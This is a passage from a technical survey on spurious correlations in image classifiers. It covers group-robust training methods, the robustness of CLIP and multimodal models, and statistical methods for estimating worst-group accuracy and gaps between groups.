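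A wider gap therefore doesn't prove that a model relies more on the other cue. When Alavi reran JTT on UrbanCars, the object gap widened from −10.1 under ERM to −16.4 under JTT. But swapping the object for one of the other type changed only 13.7% of JTT's predictions and 18.0% of ERM's. By this measure, JTT relied on the object less than ERM did, even though it did worse on cars where only the object was misleading. Whatever its cause, the loss of accuracy matters to users who often encounter such cars.

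The theory also implies that a developer does not have to remove every shortcut. If the core cue were right in 99% of cases (log-odds 4.60), two misleading cues together would outweigh it but one alone would not, so removing either would be enough.

Networks learn different shortcuts at different times, which is a further problem for methods that infer the groups. Li and colleagues compared an ERM network's predictions with the type of background and object in each image. After one epoch (a full pass through the training data), the predictions matched the background in 82.6% of images and the object in 60.6%. After two epochs, both figures were about 71%. JTT collects the first network's errors, so after one epoch it finds mostly cars with misleading backgrounds. A second epoch makes cars with misleading objects easier to find, but those with misleading backgrounds harder to find. This explains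 why the two JTT rows in the table have opposite weaknesses.

### The Last Layer Ensemble and its limits

Li and colleagues' remedy, the Last Layer Ensemble, requires a way of altering each suspected cue. On UrbanCars, it swaps backgrounds and objects between the classes. One network extracts features from all the images, but each kind of alteration has its own final layer, and unaltered images have another. A further layer estimates which kind of alteration an image resembles. For a new image x, the method combines the scores of the final layers:

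$$s(x) = \sum_d P(d \mid x)\, s_d(x)$$

Here s_d is the score from the layer trained on alteration d, and P(d | x) is the estimated probability that x resembles that alteration. Each alteration has its own layer because a single layer may not learn from all of them equally well. For example, changing an image's texture can make a watermark stand out more.

The method kept all three UrbanCars gaps within six points without group labels in training. But the developer has to know the number and types of shortcuts and needs an alteration for each. On UrbanCars, the alterations target exactly the two cues built in by Li and colleagues, who leave unknown shortcut types to future work.

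The evidence from natural images is weaker. Li and colleagues found that many ImageNet training images of cartons have a Chinese watermark. When they put a similar watermark on every validation image, a standard network's accuracy over all classes fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, while its accuracy on cartons rose by 40 points. In a comparison that retrained only the last layer, the watermark raised carton accuracy by 30 points under ERM and by 36 points after training with altered textures. But ImageNet has only 50 validation images per class, so the six-point difference is three images. Many of the other increases in shortcut reliance in this comparison were below 10% of the ERM gap. The Last Layer Ensemble reduced the watermark's effect on carton accuracy to 10 points.

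### Combinations missing from training

Reweighting cannot help a group with no training examples. The weighted training loss is

$$\sum_g w_g \sum_{i \in g} \ell_i$$

and for an empty group the inner sum is zero, whatever the weight w_g. Tsirigotis, Monteiro and colleagues (2023), in *Group Robust Classification Without Any Group Information*, tested this case with sMPI3D, a dataset of photographs of a robotic arm holding a colored object. The task is to recognize the object's shape. There are six shapes and six colors, and every shape and every color appears in training, but each shape appears in only two to five of the colors. The test set contains all 36 combinations equally. The table gives the average accuracy over the combinations.

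| Colors per shape in training | Share of combinations seen | ERM | Group DRO | JTT | uLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33.3% | 31.9% | 31.2% | 31.9% | 59.6% |
| 3 | 50.0% | 47.7% | 46.0% | 48.9% | 80.5% |
| 4 | 66.7% | 71.9% | 69.7% | 67.8% | 91.1% |
| 5 | 83.3% | 83.1% | 82.2% | 83.3% | 98.1% |

The accuracy of ERM, group DRO and JTT was close to the share of combinations seen in training, which is what a classifier would score if it got every seen combination right and every unseen one wrong. Group labels did not help group DRO, because neither the training set nor the validation set contained the missing combinations.

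Tsirigotis and colleagues' own method, uLA, works as follows:

1. Pretrain a network on the training images without using their labels.
2. Freeze it and fit a linear classifier to its features. This simple classifier tends to follow the spurious attribute, so its predictions b can stand in for the missing attribute labels.
3. Estimate from the training data how often each class y occurs with each prediction b.
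4. Train the whole network on the class labels, adding a correction to its scores h_y(x):

$$p(y \mid x) \propto \exp\left(h_y(x) + \eta \log \hat p(y \mid b)\right)$$

5. Drop the correction when classifying new images.

The setting η controls the strength of the correction. Suppose blue spheres never occur in training and b identifies the color perfectly. Then the estimated probability of "sphere" for a blue object is zero, and its logarithm is minus infinity. The correction alone rules out "sphere" for blue objects, so the network can fit the training data without learning that rule. After training, uLA removes the correction, and the network can recognize a blue sphere by its shape. To choose settings without group labels, uLA measures validation accuracy separately for each pair of true class and prediction b, and averages the results or takes the lowest.

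However, the correction does not explain uLA's gains over the other methods on sMPI3D, which Tsirigotis and colleagues attribute to the pretraining. They found a large gap between uLA and a version that used the true color labels, so the simple classifier had not recovered the colors well. On CelebA, where no group is missing, pretraining alone made little difference and the correction was necessary. They report a WGA of 86.5% there without any group labels.

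Missing combinations can also be created. Alavi trained networks to tell cats from dogs in images with four added cues (a corner patch, a color tint, a border and a faint grating), each of which matched the class 95% of the time. Among 8,000 training images, the expected number in which all four cues mismatched the class was 0.05. ERM had a WGA of zero, while JTT reached 0.2%, group DRO 34.4% and last-layer retraining 43.6%. Training on images with all four cues randomized gave 70.9%, close to the roughly 73% achievable from the animal alone. This method requires exact control over every cue. When Alavi added four more cues and randomized only the first four, accuracy fell by 42.4 points on groups where only the new cues mismatched the class.

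### More groups, more classes and slower cues

*Challenges and Opportunities in Improving Worst-Group Generalization in Presence of Spurious Features* (Joshi, Xue and colleagues, 2023) covers datasets with more classes and groups but a single spurious attribute. The SpuCoSun dataset has four types of scene, each usually paired with one of four types of object, for 16 groups. Recreational scenes, for example, usually contain sports equipment. The usual object appears in 98.5% of the images in each class, and each of the other three appears in 0.5%. SpuCoAnimals has four classes of birds and dogs, each with two kinds of background, for eight groups.

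The table gives the average WGA and average accuracy of the eight robust methods they tested, calculated from their results.

| Dataset | Classes | Groups | Mean WGA | Mean average accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 2 | 4 | 87.2% | 94.2% | 6.9 |
| CelebA | 2 | 4 | 86.8% | 90.2% | 3.4 |
| UrbanCars | 2 | 8 | 79.3% | 92.0% | 12.7 |
| SpuCoAnimals | 4 | 8 | 65.2% | 78.2% | 13.0 |
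| SpuCoSun | 4 | 16 | 65.4% | 80.5% | 15.1 |

The gap grows with the number of groups, but the datasets also differ in difficulty, and Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that a controlled comparison is impossible. They suggest that settings that suit many small groups at once are harder to find. On SpuCoSun, group DRO gave very different weights to minority groups of the same class and size, which may have led it to overfit some of them. Simple group balancing had a higher WGA than group DRO on both new datasets and on UrbanCars.

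Raising WGA seems to lower average accuracy more when a dataset has more classes. UrbanCars and SpuCoAnimals both have eight groups, but SpuCoAnimals has more classes. On UrbanCars, a method's WGA had almost no relationship with its average accuracy, while on SpuCoAnimals, methods with a higher WGA tended to have a lower average accuracy.

Joshi and colleagues also varied how quickly networks learned the spurious cue. The sports equipment in SpuCoSun was always a golf ball in the fast version, but could also be a basketball or a tennis ball in the slow version. The slow cue harmed ERM less, with a WGA of 29.3% compared with 21.9% for the fast cue. But it made the groups harder to infer, because an early network that has not fully learned the cue relies partly on the scene. JTT's WGA fell from 63.5% with the fast cue to 55.8% with the slow one, and that of SPARE, which clusters a network's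 early outputs, fell from 66.3% to 62.2%. A third group-inference method, EIIL, did slightly better with the slow cue.

### Many-to-many correlations

A background can also be associated with several classes at once. In *Spawrious*, Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues (2023) used an image generator to create pictures of four dog breeds in six settings. Each breed has its own usual background in the one-to-one version, while a pair of breeds shares a pair of backgrounds in the many-to-many version. On the hardest split, bulldogs and dachshunds appear only on beaches or in snow during training, while labradors and corgis appear only in mountains or deserts. In the test set, the two pairs swap backgrounds.

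The background narrows the choice to two breeds, and the network has to use the dog's appearance to choose between them. It must therefore learn something about the core feature, but it can still rely on the shortcut. In the test set, a network that relied completely on the background to narrow the choice would always choose from the wrong pair. None of the tested combinations appear in training, so reweighting the training examples cannot supply them.

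Lynch and colleagues report that a small pretrained network reached 47.0% accuracy on this split with ERM, 52.8% with group DRO and 58.3% with the best method they tried, which makes features from different training environments more similar. Even with a larger network, none of their methods passed 70%. Results from different papers may not be directly comparable, because *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) notes that Lynch and colleagues' paper and its official code define the many-to-many setting differently.

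### Several attributes that nobody has listed

Recent methods can avoid the trade-off on UrbanCars, but so far only with help that a developer may not have. Alavi's comparison from November 2026 includes several methods that use no group labels in training:

| Method | Background gap | Object gap | Combined gap | WGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | −8.3 | −10.1 | −61.4 | 20.0% |
| EIIL | −7.2 | −10.1 | −55.9 | 25.1% |
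| Sebra | −3.8 | −14.8 | −23.2 | 60.3% |
| ShortcutProbe | −3.1 | −3.3 | −2.9 | 88.5% |
| MD-PEEL, with exact edits | −0.2 | −1.9 | +1.0 | 94.1% |

ShortcutProbe (2025) looks for shortcut directions in a trained network's features, then refits the last layer to rely on them less. It uses validation images with class labels but no group labels. However, the UrbanCars validation set is balanced by group, so it indirectly provides some group information, as the Waterbirds set does. On the hardest many-to-many split of Spawrious, where Alavi took the validation images from the training distribution, ShortcutProbe's WGA was 32.7%, slightly below ERM's 34.1%.

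Alavi's own method, MD-PEEL, searches for shortcuts by comparing images that the network gets wrong or barely right with those it classifies most confidently. Other AI models describe the differences and propose cues that might explain them, such as a forest background. MD-PEEL then edits each suspected cue and measures how much the network's scores change. If the scores change more than they do after irrelevant edits, MD-PEEL randomizes that cue in the training images, retrains the network and repeats the search.

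The result in the table depends on a library that contained exact edits for the background and the object. When an image generator made the edits instead, WGA on UrbanCars fell to 72.0%. WGA was 46.5% on the many-to-many split of Spawrious, the best result in the comparison, and 42.8% on CelebA, slightly below ERM. On the datasets where Alavi could check, only 14% to 43% of the accepted edits had changed the background to the other type.

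Another risk is that an edit accidentally changes the core feature. In the Waterbirds experiment with a watermark, Alavi randomized the backgrounds and, in 5% of the edited images, replaced the bird with one of the other class without changing the label. Worst-group accuracy fell from 93.4% to 63.4%.

Two other recent methods do not solve the problem of unknown attributes. *Inference Dynamics* (Wang and Lu, 2026) tests Evidence Reset on UrbanCars. This method removes a cue's influence inside the network, but it needs a mask showing where the cue is in each image. *MiMu* (2025) proposes a method for reducing several shortcuts in transformers, but lists unknown shortcuts and interactions between shortcuts as unresolved.

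## Do larger pretrained models remove the problem?

The methods described so far correct a network trained on one biased dataset. A developer can also avoid that dataset by using a large model pretrained on images and text from the web. The best of these models do well even on groups that ordinary training neglects. But larger models are not reliably better, and multimodal models from 2026 still make many errors when an image shows things that don't usually go together.

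### Classification without a training set

CLIP, a model from OpenAI, consists of two networks, one for images and one for text. Training on captioned images from the web teaches them to turn an image and its caption into similar lists of numbers, called embeddings. To classify an image x, a developer writes a prompt t_c for each class c, such as "a photo of a waterbird", and picks the class whose prompt is most similar to the image:

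$$f(x) = \arg\max_c \cos\left(\phi_I(x), \phi_T(t_c)\right)$$

Here φ_I and φ_T are the image and text networks, and the cosine is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. If a photograph of a gull in a forest has a similarity of 0.24 to the waterbird prompt and 0.26 to the landbird prompt, the model predicts "landbird".

This is called zero-shot classification because it uses no training examples from the task. The skewed proportions of the Waterbirds training set therefore cannot affect it, but gulls also appear near water in the web photographs used for pretraining. Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Project-Probe-Aggregate*, report a WGA on Waterbirds of 54.2% for a CLIP model with a ResNet-50 image network and only 26.5% for one with a larger network, ViT-L/14. Adding descriptions of the groups to the prompts raised the larger model's WGA on CelebA from 27.0% to 66.9% but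 slightly lowered it on Waterbirds.

### Are larger models more robust?

In July 2026, Sarridis and colleagues published zero-shot results for 194 public models of this type. The models come from 16 families, have 63 million to 3.6 billion parameters, and were trained on 24 datasets of 13 million to 12.8 billion image-text pairs. The study measured accuracy on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet and WGA on CelebA and UrbanCars. In UrbanCars, both the background and a second object can mislead a model.

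The table gives Spearman rank correlations, which compare the models' rankings on two measures. A value of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Property of the model | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA WGA | UrbanCars WGA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Size of training dataset | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| Image resolution | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.19 |

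ImageNet accuracy is also a poor predictor of worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars, with a correlation of 0.27. Three models with ImageNet accuracies between 83% and 85% had worst-group accuracies of 86.4%, 73.6% and 31.2% on UrbanCars.

Larger models often have more training data and newer designs, so these correlations with size partly reflect those differences. Sarridis and colleagues therefore compared models from the same family with the same training data, resolution and patch size, so that only network size varied. This gave 11 sets of models and 26 pairs.

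| Test | Average change with a larger model | Pairs that improved | Pairs that got worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet accuracy | +2.6 points | 25 | 1 |
| CelebA WGA | −0.6 points | 10 | 16 |
| UrbanCars WGA | −4.2 points | 12 | 13 |

The average drop on UrbanCars comes from the SigLIP and SigLIP2 families. In their nine pairs, the larger model's WGA was 14.9 points lower on average, while in the other 17 pairs it was 1.5 points higher. The pairs also overlap, since a set of four models yields six pairs and one unusual model affects three of them. The results are therefore only weak evidence that size itself lowers WGA, though they are good evidence that a larger model does not reliably raise it.

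On UrbanCars, parameter count correlated more strongly with accuracy on the easiest images, in which both cues matched the car (0.52), than on images in which both cues were misleading (0.16). Sarridis and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at exploiting context, which helps only when the context is right. The correlation between dataset size and accuracy was about the same in both cases (0.53 and 0.54).

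The near-zero correlation for UrbanCars depends somewhat on the prompts. With the 80 prompt templates normally used for ImageNet, the correlation was 0.19 instead of 0.05. The study provides little evidence about models far larger than 3.6 billion parameters.

Still, one SigLIP model reached a zero-shot WGA of 89.2% on CelebA and 86.4% on UrbanCars. The CelebA result matches group DRO, which needs group labels for every training image, and the UrbanCars result is far above ERM. However, this model was the best of 194 by test results, and a developer without group labels would not have known to pick it. Only six models were among the top 20 on both datasets.

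### Does better training data help?

Models trained on DFNDR-2B, a curated dataset of about two billion image-text pairs, had an average WGA of 78.7% on UrbanCars. The average was 54.1% for models trained on CommonCrawl-2.5B, which Sarridis and colleagues describe as unfiltered. They attribute the whole gap to curation, but their other results don't support this:

- The averages include models with different architectures.
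- On CelebA, the two datasets were almost level (78.0% and 77.7%).
- DFNDR-2B combines filtering with a further step called dataset reinforcement. Models trained on DFN-2B, which has the filtering but not that step, averaged 62.8% on UrbanCars.
- DataComp-1B is a filtered version of the pool behind CommonPool-1B. Models trained on either averaged 62.0% on UrbanCars, although filtering went with a rise from 52.7% to 81.1% on CelebA.

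In seven sets of models that differed only in their training data, larger and curated datasets tended to give better results. Curation probably helps, but how much depends on the filter and the test.

The level of detail in the input also mattered. Many of these networks divide an image into square patches. Enlarging the patches from 16 to 32 pixels wide, which cuts the number of patches in a 224-pixel image from 196 to 49, lowered UrbanCars WGA by 6.8 points on average. It made little difference on CelebA.

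### How many errors come from the background?

Errors on images with unusual backgrounds may have causes other than the background. *Concept Regions Matter* (Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi, 2025) introduces a method to check, which groups similar patches of an image, hides each group from the network in turn, and records how much the image's similarity to the prompt drops. If hiding patches outside the object causes the largest drop, the method attributes the error to the background.

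CounterAnimals is a benchmark that splits animal photographs into an easy and a hard set to measure reliance on backgrounds. A CLIP model misclassified 32.1% of the easy images and 46.6% of the hard ones, but the share of its errors attributed to backgrounds was nearly the same, at 6.2% and 7.3%. Confusion between similar animals, such as a jaguar and a cheetah, was far more common.

Agarwal and colleagues then built COVAR, which places objects from 33 ImageNet classes on 20 kinds of background and also varies factors such as size and viewpoint. Changing the background lowered the same CLIP model's accuracy by 23.8 points on average, though the drop ranged from very small for some classes to more than 50 points for others. Background accounted for 15.6% of the model's errors on COVAR, compared with 9.1% on ordinary ImageNet images.

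COVAR suggests that larger models help little. Three models of increasing size, all trained on LAION-2B, correctly classified 59.7%, 60.2% and 61.6% of the images with changed backgrounds. Each model made background-driven errors on about 7% of all images. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that curated data reduces background reliance, but the background-driven share of errors ranged only from 15.7% to 17.1% among four ViT-L/14 models trained on different datasets.

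Shrinking the object had a much larger effect, roughly doubling the background-driven share for most models. That share reached 50.7% for a model with 32-pixel patches, compared with 30.5% for a similar model with 16-pixel patches. This fits the UrbanCars results on patch size.

### Multimodal models in 2026

Multimodal models take images and text as input and answer in text. They can be much larger than CLIP, but they also rely on which features usually appear together. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid et al., 2026) tested 16 of them, including GPT-5.6 Luna, Sonnet 5, Gemma-4 and Qwen3.8, on 554 pairs of generated images. One image in each pair shows a familiar subject, and the other shows it with a different number of some part, such as a rabbit with four ears. The models had to choose the correct count from four options.

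The models averaged 91.6% accuracy on the usual images and 49.5% on the altered ones, while people scored 98.9% and 97.5%. When a model was wrong about an altered image, it gave the usual count 77% of the time, so most errors were not random miscounts. Sonnet 5 was the most accurate on the usual images (96.9%) but got only 47.5% of the altered ones right, fewer than the much smaller open model Gemma-4-31B (64.6%).

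Larger models did better within most of the open model families. Other remedies helped only modestly. Warning the models that some images might be altered raised average accuracy on the altered ones by 4.3 points, and turning on reasoning, which was off for the main results, added 3.8 points in the four models tested. Alzahrani and colleagues also found that the models' internal activations partly contain the correct count, much like the ERM networks that learn the core feature but underuse it. Stronger models released since may do better. Four-eared rabbits are rare in practice, so these scores measure how much the models rely on expectations, not how often they make errors in ordinary use.

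Two other benchmarks, *CDH-Bench* (2026) and *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026), also report that when models make errors on edited images, they often give the answer that would normally be expected. Both find counting among the hardest tasks.

*Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports worst-group accuracy (WGA) for more ordinary scenes. It divides images into four groups by whether an object is present and whether its typical context is present. WGA was 46.3% for Qwen3-VL-8B and 47.5% for the newer Qwen3.5-9B, although average accuracy was about 60% for both. The paper's remedy, PURGE, trains a model to keep recognizing objects outside their usual context and to stop answering "yes" when only the context is present. PURGE raised WGA to 62.8% and 59.2%, respectively, but the test images came from the same constructed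 dataset as the training images.

### SpuriVerse and the effect of choosing hard questions

*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, June 2025) introduces SpuriVerse, a test that covers a wider range of cues. GPT-4o answered 55,911 multiple-choice questions about images and got 11,225 wrong. GPT-4o and then human reviewers narrowed these to 194 questions where a spurious cue seemed to explain the error, such as calling a person with ski poles a skier when the person was walking.

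For each question, an image generator made ten images with the spurious cue and ten without it. Yang, Lee and colleagues kept a question if the cue lowered the accuracy of at least one of three models by 30 percentage points or more. The final set has 124 kinds of spurious correlation, each with one original image and ten generated ones.

The 15 models tested are all now outdated. On the original images, the best closed model scored 37.1% and two open models scored 37.9%, below the 40.7% that random guessing would give. On ordinary questions from the same sources, the models scored between 64% and 85%.

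The low scores partly reflect how the questions were chosen. GPT-4o had already answered every original question incorrectly, so its score of 15.3% is unsurprising, and other models are likely to share many of its mistakes. On the generated images with the same cues, GPT-4o scored 47.0%. The 194 questions that passed human review are only 1.7% of GPT-4o's errors, though the true share may be higher because GPT-4o did the first round of screening. SpuriVerse therefore shows that such failures exist across many kinds of scene, but it doesn't establish that they are common.

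Fine-tuning, which means training a pretrained model further on new examples, raised the scores considerably. Yang, Lee and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on some of the correlations and tested it on others:

| Fine-tuning data | Original images, unseen correlations | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 81.2% |
| Original images | 45.6% | 81.4% |
| Generated images with misleading cues | 78.4% | 67.2% |
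| Generated images and ordinary questions | 64.8% | 74.5% |

The SpuriVerse paper interprets the gain as evidence of a general skill of ignoring misleading cues. But the obvious answer to every SpuriVerse question is wrong, so a model could also improve by learning to avoid obvious answers. That would explain the 14-point loss on ordinary questions, where the obvious answer is usually right.

### How fine-tuning can bring a shortcut back

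A zero-shot classifier compares an image only with the class names. If a developer instead trains a linear classifier on CLIP's image embeddings, it can use anything in them that predicts the label, including the background. Zhu and colleagues measured the effect on Waterbirds, CelebA and MetaShift, a dataset of cats and dogs in which most cats are indoors and most dogs outdoors. The table gives WGA. "ERM" is a linear classifier trained in the ordinary way, and "PPA" is Zhu and colleagues' method.

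| Network | Method | Group labels in training | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Zero-shot | No | 54.2% | 55.0% | 86.2% |
| ResNet-50 | ERM | No | 7.9% | 11.9% | 75.4% |
| ResNet-50 | Group DRO | Yes | 75.1% | 84.1% | 83.2% |
| ResNet-50 | PPA | No | 84.3% | 91.1% | 90.8% |
| ViT-L/14 | Zero-shot | No | 26.5% | 27.0% | 93.2% |
| ViT-L/14 | ERM | No | 65.9% | 28.3% | 84.6% |
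| ViT-L/14 | Group DRO | Yes | 90.8% | 88.3% | 93.9% |
| ViT-L/14 | PPA | No | 87.2% | 90.4% | 94.8% |

With ResNet-50, ordinary training on Waterbirds cut WGA from 54.2% to 7.9%, while average accuracy rose from 92.4% to 93.5%. This drop is an extreme case, and ordinary training raised Waterbirds WGA for ViT-L/14 and the three other CLIP networks in the study. Learning the wording of the prompts instead of a linear classifier gave ResNet-50 a WGA of 61.7%. Whether fine-tuning strengthens a shortcut therefore depends on the network, the dataset and which part of the model is trained.

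### Group-robust fine-tuning

PPA leaves CLIP unchanged and trains only linear classifiers on its image embeddings, in three steps:

1. Remove from each image embedding the part that lies along the embeddings of the class names, and train a classifier on what remains. If the class names pointed along the first of two coordinates, the embedding (0.8, 0.6) would become (0, 0.6). With most of the direct evidence about the class gone, this classifier has to rely more on cues such as the background.
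2. Split each class into the examples that this classifier gets right and those it gets wrong. Train a new classifier to predict these inferred groups, adding the logarithm of each group's share of the data to its score during training. As in uLA, dropping this correction afterwards keeps the classifier from favoring the common groups.
3. Add up the weights of the groups in each class to get a classifier that predicts the class.

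On Waterbirds with ResNet-50, PPA's first step misclassified 80.4% of the worst group, about the same as JTT's (78.6%). But 44.3% of the examples PPA flagged belonged to that group, compared with 24.1% for JTT. True group labels would have raised PPA's worst-group accuracy by only 2.5 points on Waterbirds and by less than one point on the other two datasets. PPA still depends on group labels for validation, because Zhu and colleagues chose the final models by worst-group validation accuracy.

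The choice of network also matters much less with PPA. Across the five CLIP networks, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds ranged from 26.5% to 54.2% zero-shot and from 83.5% to 87.2% with PPA.

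## How far can a worst-group score be trusted?

The worst group is often one of the smallest in the test set, so its accuracy is also one of the least certain. If a classifier is right on a share p of n independent test images, the 95% confidence interval for its true accuracy is approximately

$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

At 85% accuracy, the 95% confidence interval is about 2.8 points either side for the 642 waterbirds on land in the Waterbirds test set, and about 6 points for the 133 in the validation set. For the 180 blond men in the CelebA test set, it is about 5 points. Some of the differences between methods in earlier sections are much smaller. SCER beat the best older method on Waterbirds by 0.2 points, or about one image in a group of 642. Comparing two methods on the same images is somewhat more precise than these intervals suggest, because both tend to fail on the same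 hard images, but the intervals do not include the variation between training runs.

The formula fails for very small groups. If a classifier gets ten out of ten images right, the formula gives an interval of 100% to 100%. Wilson's score interval is 72% to 100% for the same result, and 34% to 100% for two out of two, which could easily happen in Delzer and Bender's validation sets. Sutariya and Petersen (2025) use Wilson's interval in *meval*, a toolbox for comparing patient groups.

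### The lowest score is biased downward

Suppose a classifier has a true accuracy of 90% on each of eight groups, and the test set has 100 examples of each. Each measured accuracy has a standard deviation of 3 points, so some groups come out above 90% and others below. WGA picks the lowest, whose expected value is only about 86%. For K equally large groups with the same true accuracy μ and standard deviation σ,

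$$E[\text{lowest measured accuracy}] \approx \mu - c_K\,\sigma$$

where c_K is 0.56 for two groups, 1.03 for four and 1.42 for eight.

The bias nearly disappears when one group is much less accurate than the others, because that group then scores lowest almost every time. It is largest when the groups are about equally accurate. Robust training tends to narrow the accuracy gaps between groups, so it can make the bias larger than it is for ERM.

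Model selection biases validation WGA upward, because the highest score among many settings is partly luck. *Co-Supervised Tree Synthesis for Interpretable Subgroup Identification and Honest Treatment Effect Inference* (2026) describes the same problem in clinical trials, where the largest of several estimated treatment effects tends to be too high. Testing the chosen model on new data removes this upward bias, but not the downward bias from taking the minimum over groups. To avoid the downward bias, a developer can use half of the test data to find the worst group and the other half to measure its accuracy. This makes the estimate less precise, and the group that looked worst in the first half may not be the worst.

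### Resampling cases or patients

For measures without a simple formula, developers often compute intervals with the bootstrap. They draw a new sample of the same size from the test cases, with replacement, and recompute the measure. After perhaps 1,000 repetitions, the interval spans the middle 95% of the results. The method assumes that the cases are independent and that there are enough of them to represent the population.

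Medical images often violate the independence assumption because one patient can supply several. If 100 patients supplied four images each, and the classifier was either right on all four of a patient's images or wrong on all four, the 400 images would contain no more information about its accuracy than 100 would. The correct confidence interval would be twice as wide as the one the formula gives. Resampling patients instead of individual images, and keeping each patient's images together, fixes this.

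Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026), in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models arise at the shared decision threshold*, measured how treating chest X-rays from the same patient as independent affects comparisons between groups. They shuffled the recorded race among patients, so that any remaining difference between the groups was due to chance. A test at the 5% level should then find a difference about 5% of the time. For the false positive rate (the share of images without a finding that the model flags), the test found a difference 5% of the time when they resampled patients and 52% of the time when they treated every image as independent.

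### Correcting the gap between groups

Sampling error also exaggerates the gap between the best and the worst group. In the example with eight equally accurate groups, the expected gap is about 8.5 points. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, show that all the common summaries of differences between groups have this upward bias. For the variance between groups, they can calculate it exactly:

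$$E[\text{observed variance}] = \text{true variance} + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sigma_k^2$$

where σ_k is the standard error of group k's score. In the example, the observed variance is 9 squared points on average, although the true variance is zero. Subtracting the average squared standard error removes the bias.

Bootstrapping reintroduces the bias, because each resample adds new sampling error to the error already in the data. Lum and colleagues therefore subtract roughly twice as much from each resample's variance estimate. They simulated 5,000 cases in 100 groups with equal true performance. The 95% bootstrap intervals contained the true variance more than 99% of the time with the double correction, but never with the single correction or no correction. When true performance differed between the groups, the intervals contained the true variance in 93% to 95% of simulations with the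 double correction, 60% to 68% with the single correction and 10% to 15% with no correction.

The correction can change the conclusion of an audit. Lum and colleagues trained a model on US census data to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. Without the correction, its true positive rate (the share of high earners it identified) seemed to vary between races and between age groups. With the double correction, the intervals for that variation included zero.

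This method needs a good standard error for every group, and very small groups have too little data to estimate one. A group with ten correct answers out of ten has an estimated standard error of zero and contributes nothing to the correction. The variance also measures the spread across all groups rather than how bad the worst one is. Lotfinia and colleagues still measure the gap between the best and worst groups, but compare it with the gap expected by chance. In each resample, they subtract each group's original score from its resampled score before computing the gap, so that only sampling error remains.

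### Testing many groups

If 20 groups all perform equally well and a developer tests each one independently at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) applies it when comparing each patient group with all other patients. The correction is valid regardless of how the tests are related, but it makes real differences harder to detect.

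The same correction gives a lower bound for the worst group. If the lowest of eight group accuracies is 86%, measured on 100 examples, a corrected Wilson bound gives about 95% confidence that no group's true accuracy is below 75%.

The Bonferroni correction gives wider bounds than necessary when groups overlap, as "women" and "women over 60" do, because the errors in their estimated scores are related. *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (Cherian and Candès, 2023) instead uses the bootstrap to estimate the largest such error across all the groups, scaled by group size, and derives bounds that hold for every group at once. An auditor can then choose a group after seeing the results if it belongs to a collection fixed in advance. The method assumes a large sample that the model did not train on, and its bounds are loose for small groups.

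Cherian and Candès use a less strict standard for flagging groups that need attention, which limits the expected share of flags that are wrong. They applied it to COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, using data on 6,781 people in 58 groups defined by race, gender and age. They flagged groups whose false positive rate seemed to be more than five percentage points above average, while keeping the expected share of wrong flags at 10%.

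### Borrowing data from other groups

These corrections make the uncertainty explicit but do not reduce it. One way to reduce it is to use data from similar groups. Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024), in *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, studied a model that predicts whether diabetes patients will return to hospital. Their test sets of 5,000 patients had 32 groups by race, age and gender, nearly half of them with fewer than 25 patients. In its simplest form, their method estimates the performance of each group as

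$$\hat\mu_{group} = \theta_0 + \theta_{race} + \theta_{age} + \theta_{gender} + \theta_{group}$$

A penalty pulls every term except θ_0 toward zero. The method returns each group's own score if there is no penalty, and the same estimate for all groups if the penalty is very strong. Herlihy and colleagues choose the strength by cross-validation, which tests each candidate value on data left out of the fit. The estimates were much more accurate than the groups' own scores, especially for small groups, and the confidence intervals were up to 20% narrower while remaining reliable. A rival method's intervals were narrower still but contained the true value too rarely. *SureMap* (2024) also finds that pooling information helps small groups most.

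Pooling assumes that a group resembles others that share its attributes, and spurious correlations can make this assumption badly wrong. In Liu and colleagues' ERM results, accuracy averaged over the two backgrounds was 86% for landbirds and 84% for waterbirds, and accuracy averaged over the two kinds of bird was 86% on land and 85% on water. A model with only separate effects for bird and background would predict 85% for waterbirds on land, but the actual accuracy was 72.6%. Herlihy and colleagues' term for each group can capture such a failure, but the penalty may remove most of that term's effect when the group is tiny. Adding a term for whether the bird matches the background would help, but the developer would have to suspect the shortcut already.

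### Using unlabeled data

Unlabeled cases can also help when correct labels are expensive. In *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference*, Gao and Gronsbell (2026) use the labeled cases in each group to learn how the true outcome depends on the model's score and on other variables, such as age. They then estimate the missing outcomes and compute error rates from these estimates. They tested the method on a model that detects depression from hospital discharge summaries, with 872 labeled patients and 28,766 unlabeled ones. The method reduced the variance of the estimated differences between white and non-white patients by at least 43.5%, narrowing the intervals by about 25%.

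The main assumption is that the labeled patients are a random sample of the same population. If doctors label only the difficult cases, the estimates can be wrong. An earlier method also assumes a particular mathematical relationship between score and outcome. In one simulation where this assumption was false, the earlier method's 95% intervals contained the true difference only about 70% of the time with 400 labels, and less than 40% with 1,000. Gao and Gronsbell's method avoids this assumption, but still needs enough labeled cases in every group.

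A wide confidence interval for the difference between groups can include zero even when a model performs differently across them. Herlihy and colleagues detected no differences in the hospital model's false negative rate between groups, but concluded that the samples were too small to tell whether any existed.

### Same ranking, different errors

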